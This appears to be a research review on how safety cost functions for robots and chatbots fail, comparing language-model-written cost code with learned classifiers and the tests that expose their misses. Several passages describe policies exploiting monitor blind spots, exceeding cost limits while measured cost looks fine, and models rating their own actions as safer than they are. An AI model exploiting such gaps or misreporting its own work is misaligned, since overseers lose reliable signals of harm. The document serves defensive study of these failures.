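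### Steps that are each harmless

Code that checks one state at a time can also allow every step of a harmful sequence. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that risks from language-model agents often come from combinations of individually harmless actions.

For the shop robot, passing a worker once at 0.6 m may be acceptable, but passing her 40 times in an hour could stop her from working. A cost budget doesn't help, because 40 passes with a coded cost of 0 still add up to 0. The code would need memory to count the passes, and someone would have to decide how many are too many.

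### Harm by omission

A robot can also cause harm by leaving something undone. Suppose it opens a gate to reach the loading bay and drives off without closing it. Code that checks each action against a list of forbidden ones does not flag this, because opening the gate and driving away are both allowed.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, measured how often this happens with coding agents. They call a required safety step that an agent never takes an "unfulfilled obligation". They tested agents built with two models on SusVibes, a set of real programming tasks with separate tests for whether the code works and whether it is secure. They kept only the runs whose code worked, and another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged whether each unsafe run involved a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation or both.

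| Share of working runs | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 75.82% | 80.77% |
| With a forbidden action | 33.52% | 30.00% |
| With an unfulfilled obligation | 45.60% | 56.92% |

Going by these labels, a checker that caught every forbidden action would still have missed 56% of the unsafe DeepSeek runs and 63% of the unsafe GLM runs. In one run, the agent was asked to add a "remember me" option to a website's login. It wrote code that passed the functional tests but never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login still worked.

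The split depends on one model's labels, and the agents were not training against cost code, so the study can't establish a rate for constrained learners. It does show that omissions can account for a large share of the harm in a real task.

Omissions are also hard to spot in a full record of what an agent did. Feng and colleagues built a test from 240 real runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations, and had two engineers correct the labels. The best of 14 existing models identified only 48.97% of the missing steps. Five of the models found an average of 43% of the missing steps when at most four actions came after the earliest obligation arose, and 25% when more than 16 did.

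Cost code can catch an omission if it checks the state of the world and has a deadline:

```python
return 1 if state.gate_open and state.seconds_since_exit > 30 else 0
```

Without the deadline, the robot doesn't break the rule at any particular step, because it could always close the gate later. The code could return 0 at every step until the episode ended with the gate still open. A 30-second deadline fixes this, but gives a learner no reason to close the gate any sooner.

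The word "eventually" causes a similar problem. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", Andresel and colleagues expected a formula that requires the system to keep returning to a safe state. The generated formula required only one visit, so a robot could satisfy it by stopping at its charging station once and never going back.

### How often do models get the rule wrong?

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. On the first attempt, the share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The models dated from 2025, so current ones may do better.

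The errors were concentrated in rules about exceptions and exclusive permissions. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. The typical mistake was to write "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which places no limit on override when one of them holds. The same mistake in the shop would turn "the robot may use the aisle except while someone is on the ladder" into "if nobody is on the ladder, the robot may use the aisle". Cost code based on the second sentence would never return 1. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and the others could only listen. Of its translations, 27% were correct, and many covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

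#### Rules about time

Time is another common source of error. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* found that "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a fixed prohibition, which would keep a car waiting after the light had changed. Leaving out time made that rule too broad, but it can also make a rule too narrow or wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that generated legal code included time only when explicitly requested. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), misread timing accounted for nearly half of the errors from direct prompting on aerospace requirements.

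#### When a wrong answer is a reasonable one

Some apparent errors are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Andresel and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 36 difficult requirements, after removing overlapping examples from its prompts. It matched the expert's reading in 50.0% of cases. Accepting other plausible readings raised the score to 63.9%, so five of the 18 answers first marked wrong were reasonable. In safety training, however, a learner trained on a plausible but unintended reading can still do what the rule's author wanted to prevent.

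An older result on the same 36 requirements suggests that the author can supply much of what is missing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that OpenAI's Codex model got 44.4% right on its own and 86.1% when a user could correct its interpretation. The survey also describes a benchmark for planning problems in which more than 96% of translations were valid code, but only 24.8–34.2% had the right meaning.

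Existing code in the prompt can mislead a model too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a faulty program, and asked for a formal specification to check the program against. Some specifications described what the program did instead of what the requirement asked for, so the faulty program passed. E2CFD's prompts include the original cost function, and a model could similarly copy that function's gaps into the code it writes.

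### Do the errors lean narrow or broad?

In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, the errors tended to make formulas narrower than the requirements. They counted 32 cases in which a formula left out part of the requirement, 23 in which it could be true even though the requirement was broken, and only seven in which it added an implication that the requirement did not contain. These counts can't be turned into a ratio of misses to false alarms, because one formula could have several errors, and leaving out an exception makes a rule broader.

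The direction of the error also depends on what the code does by default. Cost code usually returns 0 unless a condition is met, so a forgotten hazard becomes a miss. Code that controls access to files often refuses every request that no rule allows, so a forgotten case becomes a false alarm. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) generated access code from written policies and reported a pass rate of 98.9% on negative tests but 82.2% on positive ones. If positive tests are requests that the code should grant, most of the failures were requests it wrongly refused.

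However, a safe default does not prevent every error. If the policy lets patients see "their own records" and the code omits "their own", any patient can see every patient's records. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) therefore describes a separate check for this kind of qualifier.

Rules written by people also don't err consistently towards either misses or false alarms. In tests by Ma and colleagues, experts' rules for household robots missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs and raised no false alarms, while those for code-running agents missed one unsafe run but flagged 31 safe ones. For generated cost code, the default of 0 and the errors in temporal logic both suggest more misses than false alarms, but no study appears to have compared the two directly.

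### The case for trusting the model, and for reading literally

A language model can sometimes translate a vaguely worded rule correctly. Newcomb and Ochoa rated one requirement as both ambiguous and hard, yet 97% of its translations were correct. Models can also infer constraints that a rule leaves unstated, as one did from context in Seffo and colleagues' kitchen scenario. An engineer who had to spell out every such detail might forget more of them than the model does.

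Literal code also has advantages. Anyone who reads the first shop predicate can see the number 0.5 and the word "stocking" and ask whether they are right. Staff can learn that the robot keeps half a metre away and plan around it. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare explicit rules with the decisions of a language-model classifier. On a five-point scale, the practitioners rated the rules 4.83 for ease of improvement and 4.80 for trust, and the classifier 2.73 and 2.77.

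In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built a system in which a person states in English what a robot must not do. A language model translates the statement into temporal logic, and the person checks the formula before the robot uses it. The paper cites earlier research in which even experts found it easier to check a formula than to write one.

That check works best for choices that are visible in the code. A reviewer can question the half-metre limit because it is written there, but nothing in the code would prompt a question about blocking someone's way out. The model's choices can also change from one attempt to the next. Newcomb and Ochoa compared pairs of formulas that the same model had written for the same requirement, and found that only 37–67% of pairs had the same structure, depending on the model. Some of the differences were two ways of writing the same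 rule, but a reviewer would have to work out which ones.

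## How do the errors of learned cost classifiers differ?

A learned cost classifier is a trained model that takes the rule and a description of the current situation and predicts whether the situation breaks the rule. The learner trains on that prediction as it would on the output of cost code, so nobody has to write conditions such as `working` or `too_close` for the shop robot.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, built an early version from two existing language models. It works in four steps:

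1. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule into a short, plain statement.
2. A smaller model, the encoder, turns that statement into an embedding $h_c$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A program with fixed templates, the descriptor, turns the agent's observation into a sentence, and the encoder turns this into an embedding $h_o$.
4. The system compares the two embeddings and returns a cost of 1 if they are similar enough.

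$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_o)>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. The threshold $T$ was 0.4 for a grid world and 0.55 for a simulated robot.

A description of a state can be close in meaning to a rule even when the state doesn't violate it. In the shop, the sentence "the robot is 0.3 m from an electrician kneeling at the shelf" is close in meaning to the rule about people working near the shelves, so the classifier would probably flag this state, which the literal code missed. But "the robot is waiting 3 m from people stocking the shelves" is also close to the rule, although the robot is obeying it.

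To train the encoder, Lou and colleagues used pairs of rules and taught it to give similar embeddings to rules that forbid the same thing. It needed no examples of violations. They then measured its predictions on a grid with lava, water and grass:

| Encoder | Share of flags that were correct | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| With this training | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Without it | 87.4% | 86.6% |

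The trained classifier missed 2% of violations, and about one in ten of its flags was a false alarm. Agents trained on its predictions broke the rules about as rarely as agents trained on the true cost, and less often on some tasks. Lou and colleagues suggest that the false alarms helped, because the classifier may flag risky but permitted moves, such as walking along the edge of a hazard. Flagging such moves would have the same effect as a safety margin in code.

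The condensing step also reduced violations. On a map with a single safe path through lava, agents averaged 3.2 per episode with it and 6.8 without it, for a similar reward. Asking a language model directly whether each situation broke the rule worked less well than comparing embeddings, although GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old.

### Scoring a whole episode

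Some rules depend on what happened earlier. One observation isn't enough to tell whether an agent has touched lava more than five times, or whether it stepped in water before it reached the lava. *From Text to Trajectory* introduced TTCT, a classifier that scores the whole episode so far.

The researchers recorded an agent acting at random and used a program to match the recordings with rules the agent broke. From these pairs, TTCT learned to give a recording and a rule similar embeddings if the agent breaks the rule in the recording. During policy training, TTCT compares the two embeddings at every step and returns a cost of 1 if their similarity reaches a threshold. Otherwise, another part of the model gives the step a cost between 0 and 1, depending on how far it moves the agent towards a violation. Under a rule against touching lava more than eight times, this cost was highest at the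 eighth touch, the last one allowed.

In a test on pairs of recordings and rules, TTCT caught 98.2% of violations, and 80.8% of its flags were correct. Its overall accuracy was 98%, which implies that only about 8% of the pairs were violations and that it flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. Because harmless pairs were so much more common, even that low rate made nearly a fifth of its flags false.

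The researchers then trained policies with three constrained algorithms, once on TTCT's costs and once on the true cost. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent broke its rule.

| Algorithm | Grid, TTCT | Grid, true cost | Robot, TTCT | Robot, true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| FOCOPS | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

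TTCT gave fewer violations than the true cost every time, with about the same or higher reward, even though its cost had errors. The true cost in this experiment arrived only at the moment of violation, which also ended the episode, so the learner received little information about the steps that led there. On the robot task, an agent trained with no cost broke the rule in 32% of episodes, and two of the three algorithms broke it more often than that when trained with the true cost.

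Removing the partial costs increased violations in five of the six cases, though TTCT still did better than the true cost in four. A partial cost for a permitted step is a small false alarm, and here the false alarms made the agents safer. Even so, the best version broke its rule in one episode out of ten.

### A classifier for several agents

Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, extended the approach to teams. Their system, SMALL, appeared in 2026 and combines two signals for each agent $i$ at each step $t$:

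$$\hat c^{\,i}_t=v^i_t\cdot\max(0,\,d^{\,i}_t).$$

Here $d$ is a score based on the similarity between the rule and the agent's situation, and it determines whether the situation is relevant. The term $v$ is a small language model's yes-or-no answer to whether the agent is breaking the rule.

Multiplying the small model's answer by the similarity has the same drawback as joining conditions with `and`. If the model wrongly answers no, the cost is zero however relevant the situation is. If it correctly answers yes but the similarity is low, the cost is small, and a modest reward may outweigh it.

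The paper gives no accuracy figures for the classifier, but it counts true violations. These are the results for two four-legged robots on the easiest map:

| Version | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cost signal | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SMALL with random numbers for the rule's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |

SMALL cut the true cost by about three quarters and lost little reward. Without the yes-or-no answer, the cost fell slightly further, but the reward dropped by more than half because the agents avoided situations that were only related to the rule. Another version, which the paper describes as relying on the encoder alone, kept its reward at 12.5 with a cost of 10.8. The descriptions of these two versions are hard to tell apart, so the effect of the yes-or-no answer is uncertain. No team trained on the true cost, so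 we can't tell from this experiment how much harm the classifier's errors did.

SMALL and the system by Lou and colleagues both depend on a hand-written descriptor. If the descriptor has no template for a vase, the encoder receives no information about the vase and the classifier cannot flag a collision with it. Wang and colleagues call their own descriptor brittle because a new sensor or data format can break it. A classifier can therefore inherit omissions from ordinary code. The earlier proof about identical observations also applies to a classifier, since that proof holds for any function of the observation.

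### Two classifiers, the same 1,000 responses

The most complete count of both kinds of error comes from chatbot text. Results may differ for robot states, but the training problem has the same form, since the chatbot earns reward for being helpful while a cost model measures harm. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared their cost model, CS-RLHF, with that of an earlier system, Safe-RLHF. For this comparison, they trained their model on the older model's training data and tested both on the same 1,000 responses.

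| | Safe-RLHF model | CS-RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught | 534 of 534 | 526 of 534 |
| Unsafe responses missed | 0 | 8 |
| Safe responses passed | 44 of 466 | 444 of 466 |
| Safe responses flagged | 422 | 22 |

The older model flagged 956 of the 1,000 responses, including all 534 unsafe ones. A program that flagged everything would also have caught all 534, so the model's result is little evidence that it can tell unsafe responses from safe ones. The newer model missed 1.5% of unsafe responses and flagged 4.7% of safe ones.

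Pandit and colleagues attribute many of the older model's false positives to alarming words. The older model gave a high harm score to an answer telling a novelist that a character can't pick a lock without tools and should call a locksmith. It also flagged a refusal, apparently because the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". On XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain such words, the older model classified 18 correctly and a version of the newer one classified 225.

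The CS-RLHF model caught every unsafe response in an earlier test, but that test contained only 21, and the model missed some in a later one. In the later test, people checked 1,000 responses written by the Safe-RLHF chatbot. The older cost model passed only 94 of them, of which eight were unsafe. The CS-RLHF model, this time trained on 2,500 selected examples, passed 786, of which 72 were unsafe. The later test's prompts were probably harder than the earlier test's, since they included many attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

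The false alarms may also have made the chatbot less safe. With the older training method, replacing the Safe-RLHF cost model with the newer one raised the share of responses that human judges rated safe from 64.0% to 75.3%. On JailbreakBench, an outside benchmark, the share of safe responses rose from 57.0% to 71.0%. A likely reason is that a chatbot gains little by giving a safe answer if the cost model classifies that answer as harmful too, though the Safe-RLHF model's graded scores would still have given the chatbot some guidance.

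### How learning from comparisons goes wrong in both directions

The older model learned partly from comparisons, in which people judged which of two responses was more harmful. It also learned from labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe. The two can conflict. Suppose a safe response has a score $C$, where a positive score means unsafe, and an even safer response has a fixed score of −0.9. With $N$ comparisons between them and $K$ labels, training minimises

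$$L(C)=-N\log\sigma(C+0.9)-K\log\sigma(-C),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The comparisons push $C$ up because this response is the more harmful of the two, while the labels push it down because the response is safe. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K}=\sigma(C)\,\big(1+e^{C+0.9}\big).$$

For $C=0.1$, the right-hand side is about 2. Five responses can form ten pairs, or two comparisons per label, so Pandit and colleagues conclude that five responses are enough to make the classifier label a safe one unsafe. Their example treats all ten pairs as comparisons between the same two responses, so it overstates how strongly the comparisons push the classifier toward this error, though it gets the direction right.

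Learning from comparisons produced the opposite error on robots. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out that comparisons show which episode was worse but not by how much. The size of the difference matters because a robot that hits one obstacle often goes on to hit more, so a few episodes have very high costs.

Suppose 90 episodes cost 10 each and another 10 cost 150 each. The average cost is 24, which is over a limit of 20. A model that scores the 10 high-cost episodes at 60 ranks every episode correctly, but its average is 15, so the policy appears to be within the limit.

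Li and colleagues tested this on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They also tested Chirra and colleagues' method, which infers costs from stretches of behaviour that an evaluator has marked safe or unsafe. The table shows the true cost of the trained policies.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true cost | Trained on comparisons | Trained on marked stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
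| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 4.26 |

The comparison method exceeded the limit on all three tasks. The method that used marked stretches produced very cautious policies, as expected, since it can label safe states unsafe but not the reverse. Which way a classifier errs therefore depends on how it was trained and where it is used, and even the same kind of training data can produce either error.

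### Code and classifier side by side

| | Cost code | Learned cost classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the missed region | Follows the conditions in the program | Irregular, and depends on the training examples |
| Usual direction of error | Probably towards misses | Either, depending on training and threshold |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Same conditions as before; new hazards get 0 | Hard to predict |
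| Repeatability | Fixed once written, but drafts differ | Fixed once trained, but retraining can change it |
| Can a person read the gap? | Wrong conditions yes, absent ones rarely | No, only by testing examples |
| Repair | Edit the program | Add examples and retrain, or move the threshold |

A learned classifier's errors can depend on how a person is described. If the shop code applies only to people who are "stocking", it misses every electrician, at any distance from the shelf. A classifier might catch an electrician beside the shelf but miss a "technician" in the same place, because the two descriptions have different embeddings. Pandit and colleagues warn that a model that relies on alarming words can also miss harmful text that doesn't contain them.

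Most cost code returns 0 by default, so it misses any hazard the code leaves out. A classifier has no such default, and its errors can be misses or false alarms. Lowering the threshold $T$ in the system by Lou and colleagues would catch more violations but also raise more false alarms.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** Code that checks the distance to a person works the same way in a new shop if the sensors do, but a classifier that works well in one setting may not work well in the next. Anwar and colleagues trained several classifiers on demonstrations by a four-legged robot that kept out of a forbidden area, then used them to train two other robots. Their own classifier transferred well. A rival classifier had matched it on the original robot. On the new robots, the rival ruled out so many states that the agents committed no violations but earned less reward than agents with no constraint, whose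 episodes ended as soon as they entered the area. TTCT also transferred well when its developers moved it to a new grid world.

Finished code and a frozen classifier both return the same answer for the same input. Answers can differ between versions, when a language model writes another draft of the code or someone retrains the classifier. Li and colleagues retrain their classifier while the policy is learning, so the cost of a state can change during training. SMALL queries a language model at every step, and those answers could also vary if the model samples them at random.

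A reviewer can at least read the conditions in the shop code, but reading the 110 million parameters of TTCT's text encoder would not reveal its misses or false alarms. A classifier's score can, however, show that a case was close. With a cut-off of 0.5, the CS-RLHF model gave 0.005 to the harmless answer about the lock and about 0.35 to a harmless refusal. A person could review the cases near the cut-off, whereas code that returns only 0 or 1 doesn't show which cases were close.

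Deleting the `working` condition fixes the shop code for every electrician at once and leaves the distance check unchanged. Retraining a classifier on electricians might also change its outputs for customers. Retraining can still work well. On the Goal task, Li and colleagues improved their classifier with new labels from the current policy's episodes, which lowered the true cost from 22.70 to 18.50.

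In practice, the two kinds of repair can look alike. Xue and colleagues judge each draft of their cost code as a classifier, by its error rates on recorded data. If no draft meets both targets, they keep the one that catches the most known unsafe samples and comes closest to the intended false-alarm rate.

### Do classifiers fail more visibly than code?

Some results suggest that engineers could spot a bad classifier from low reward in the training log, whereas errors in cost code might not show up there. On the Goal task, the policy trained on marked stretches earned a reward of 5.78, compared with 23.50 for the policy trained on the true cost. Anyone who knew roughly what reward to expect would have noticed the difference. They would have noticed just as easily the drop in SMALL's reward without the yes-or-no answer and the low rewards in the transfer experiment by Anwar and colleagues.

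All of these were false alarms. The policy that Li and colleagues trained on comparisons failed without any such sign. On the Goal task, its reward was 24.26, slightly better than with the true cost, and the classifier's cost had settled within its limit, but the true cost was 35% over the limit. On the Button task, the reward was again almost the same as with the true cost (9.01 compared with 8.96), but the true cost was 27% over. Li and colleagues could see the violations only because the simulator also recorded the true cost.

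Code can fail visibly too. The second draft for Push2 flagged 40% of safe recordings, and the rule that banned all pouring would have stopped a robot from watering plants. Whether an error shows up in the log depends mainly on whether it is a miss or a false alarm. The claim that code fails invisibly is partly right, because code that returns 0 by default probably produces more misses.

### Reward favours the misses of both

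When an unsafe state has a predicted cost of zero, a learner keeps the full reward for it, whether the prediction came from code or a classifier. Wachi and colleagues used learned classifiers as the filters in their safety-hacking experiments.

A frozen classifier misses the same inputs every time rather than failing at random. Even if it catches 98% of violations in a test, a policy can keep earning high reward from the violations it misses, because the classifier predicts no cost for them.

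The retraining result on the Goal task gives some indirect evidence. The classifier trained only on earlier recordings let the policy exceed the limit of 20, and retraining it with labels from the policy's own episodes corrected this. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to differences between the recordings and the policy's behaviour. Selection by reward could have caused those differences, but so could any other change in behaviour during training. None of these studies measured how often a policy entered states its classifier missed before and after training.

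The irregular shape of the regions a classifier misses may make them somewhat harder for a robot to exploit. A robot with imprecise motors could have trouble staying inside a small missed region, whereas a missing line of code may leave a gap that covers a whole room. A chatbot doesn't have this trouble, because it can repeat a missed phrase word for word.

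## How can a miss be found when the measured cost looks fine?

The delivery robot that drives through a missed hazard in 90% of its episodes has a coded cost of 0.1, exactly its budget. Running the cost code on more episodes would not reveal the problem, because the code returns 0 for the missed hazard every time. Someone has to compare the code's output with another source, such as a simulator, a labelled recording, a person or a second program.

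If that source is based on the same misreading of the rule, it will match the code and both will be wrong. The table lists five sources, from most to least independent.

| Source | Why its errors may differ from the code's | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own cost | It uses the true state of every object | Objects to which the designers gave no cost |
| States labelled unsafe in advance | The labels come from real events or experts | Hazards that nobody recorded |
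| A person watching the trained policy | People judge by the rule's purpose | Rare events, small excesses, omitted steps |
| A second program, written separately | Its author may read the rule differently | Mistakes that both authors make |
| The model that wrote the code | It may do better on a second look | Anything it misunderstood the first time |

Xue and colleagues could measure the true cost of their policies because Safety-Gymnasium already had a cost function for every task. This is the best check, but it is often unavailable because engineers need generated code most when no such function exists. A person can look for misses instead, but needs information that the code doesn't have. For example, if the lidar doesn't detect a low crate, a person can see the crate in a video but not in the lidar log.

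### Two programs can share a mistake

A second program can check millions of states with little computation, but programs by different authors often contain the same errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write one program 69 times, using 23 models and three programming languages. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking 15 conditions on radar points. Each condition is a yes-or-no question, much like a piece of cost code. The 48 versions that passed an entry test ran on the same million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

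Many of the faulty versions made the same geometric error. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. These versions computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05.

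Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found shared failures across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A majority vote among three programs improved reliability 43% as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all three, the figure was 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest and smallest permitted inputs. Cost code for a numerical rule often fails near such limits.

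A different model is therefore a better second author than the same one, but it's unclear whether this will remain true as models improve. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers on benchmark questions.

A second author can also pick up a misreading from the first author's code, explanations or tests, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns. Giving the second author only the rule and a description of the observation is safer, but if that description omits the vase, both programs will probably omit it too.

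### Can a model check its own code?

In *LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model reviews a reward function it wrote for a group of robots. The model lists the task's sub-goals, writes the function, then checks that it covers every sub-goal listed. This check can catch a sub-goal that the model listed but didn't code, but not one it never listed, though a person may do the review instead. The scoring function in E2CFD has a similar weakness, because a language model writes both that function and the cost code it judges.

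Showing a model its own code makes its tests worse. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and asked the same models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step or verify its tests did not close the gap. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the code's lines on average, so line coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, did not reveal the difference.

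A model may also rate its own work too favorably. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than the same content when the prompt doesn't present it as theirs. The effect was strongest when the model acted and gave the rating in the same turn.

*Accepted but Wrong* (2026), however, found no sign that models are especially likely to miss their own errors. It tested code repairs that models made after a software library had changed. On average, a model's tests let through 16.1% of its own wrong repairs, and tests by other models let through 18.7%. The test writer's ability seemed to matter more than whether it had also written the repair. The models' prompt for writing tests was designed for a writer who hasn't seen the repair, which may explain why the result differs from that of Konstantinou and colleagues.

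Tests written without seeing the code can be wrong too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. Depending on the model, the suites rejected 13–84% of wrong programs, but only 30–56% of the suites accepted a correct program written by a person. When a generated test and the cost code disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong.

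### What does catching 100 out of 100 prove?

Suppose the cost code flags all 100 states in a set of known unsafe ones, which is as many as PROCO ever has. If the code misses a fraction $p$ of unsafe states, the chance that it catches 100 drawn at random is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03 .$$

The perfect score therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 unsafe states, with all of them correctly flagged.

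Random tests can miss many faulty programs. Ron and colleagues tested 48 programs that had each passed 200 out of 200 random tests, and 21 of them failed on at least one of the million inputs. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs, or about 1%, which gives it a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests. The other 20 each failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs, so each had at least an 82% chance of passing.

For cost code, the larger problem is that the bound applies only to states drawn the way the sample was. Suppose a robot's recordings contain two kinds of unsafe state. 97% are collisions with pillars, which the code flags, and 3% are collisions with low crates, which it misses. A policy trained on this code learns to avoid the pillars, but it can drive through the crates whenever they block a shortcut. The miss rate is then 3% on the recordings and 100% on the unsafe states that the trained policy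 visits. A larger sample of the old recordings would give a more precise estimate of the 3% but wouldn't reveal the higher rate.

Engineers must therefore repeat the test on states the trained policy visits. They can draw states at random from its episodes, keep those the code did not flag, and have an independent source label them. If none of 300 such states is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged steps that are unsafe is 1%. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that still allows nearly ten missed violations.

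Checking whole episodes gives a more useful bound. If 300 episodes contain no violation, the bound is 1% of episodes. A simulator with its own cost function can check them automatically. Whether a person can check them depends on the task. Watching 300 walker episodes takes only 40 minutes, but nobody could tell 2.34 m/s from 2.36 m/s by eye. The engineers need a fresh sample after every repair to the code, because the retrained policy may visit different states.

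### Testing the code directly

Simple tests can expose large errors before any training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks for reward functions, which also apply to cost functions, and tried them on published rewards for self-driving cars. One check compares a trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher.

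It is easy to write a reward that ranks outcomes in the wrong order. If a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1,000-metre trip and loses 100 points for a crash, crashing halfway scores 400 and staying parked scores 0. A penalty of 600 would correct the order by lowering the crash's score to −100. But if the car had only a 10% chance of arriving safely and otherwise crashed halfway, driving would still average 10 points, so the reward would favour it over parking.

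A second check for this problem is to calculate the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. All nine functions scored driving at least as high as parking even at a rough estimate of the crash rate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, although one of the functions came from a racing game. Human experts wrote these functions, so large errors are not unique to language models.

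The equivalent of the first check for cost code is to run it on recordings of a crash, which should incur a cost, and a parked car, which should not. A cost budget of zero removes the need to choose the right penalty, but only if the code flags the crash.

Researchers have since measured how well language models write tests and specifications for ordinary software. Their results suggest where tests of cost code need the most care.

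#### Values on each side of a threshold

For the rule "do not come within 2 cells of the stove", a tester would try distances of 1, 2 and 3 cells and expect costs of 1, 1 and 0. The faulty line that used `<` returns 1, 0 and 0. The expected costs have to come from the rule, because if a model gets them by running the code, the faulty code will pass the test.

Language models often leave out unusual values when they write such tests. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran, average coverage of true-or-false inputs was above 93%, but the tests tried negative numbers in only 23.8% of the cases where they applied, missing values in 34.8% and empty inputs in 38.8%. In cost code, these could be a robot running backwards, a sensor with no reading and an empty list of people.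 An engineer who asks a model for tests should name such values in the request.

Threshold tests can't find every boundary error. For example, they would not have caught the misses in the walker code, which came from changes of speed within a step.

#### Inputs that the code never reads

A tester can vary one number in the observation at a time, over its full range, and record whether the cost ever changes. The tester has to repeat this from many different states, because when the code joins conditions with `and`, changing one number may have no effect unless the other conditions hold.

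The result is a list of inputs that the code seems to ignore. Knox and colleagues include a similar check for rewards, since leaving an outcome out of a reward function gives it no weight. A long list is not necessarily a fault. The walker code ignores 16 of its 17 inputs, which is reasonable for a rule about speed. But if the list for the box-pushing world includes the box's position, a reviewer has reason to ask whether the box matters. The list can't include anything that no sensor measures, such as the height of a crate.

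#### Inserting each hazard

A more direct test is to place each kind of hazard in the simulator, make the robot violate the rule, and pass the resulting sensor readings to the cost code. If the cost stays at 0 when the robot hits a vase, there is a miss, either because the code omitted the vase or because the lidar failed to detect it. Someone other than the code's author should list the hazards, perhaps from accident reports, because a list based on the prompt would repeat the prompt's omissions.

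No one appears to have published results of this test for generated cost code. The closest evidence comes from inserting faults into ordinary software. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) took 420 functions from real projects and asked five language models to write conditions that each function's result must satisfy. They ran the conditions first on the correct function, then on about 24 faulty versions.

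| Model | Conditions held on the correct function | Conditions also flagged every faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% |

Two thirds of Claude's conditions that held on the correct function missed at least one fault. Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 such misses by the two models. In 78% of them, the conditions were too loose about the returned value, for example checking only its type or a rough range.

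*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a small example of a loose condition. The generated specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter passed its automatic verifier, but for a lower-case letter it required only that the result be some capital letter. A program that turned every "a" into "Q" would also have passed. The specification also wrongly rejected valid inputs such as "+", so it had both a miss and a false alarm.

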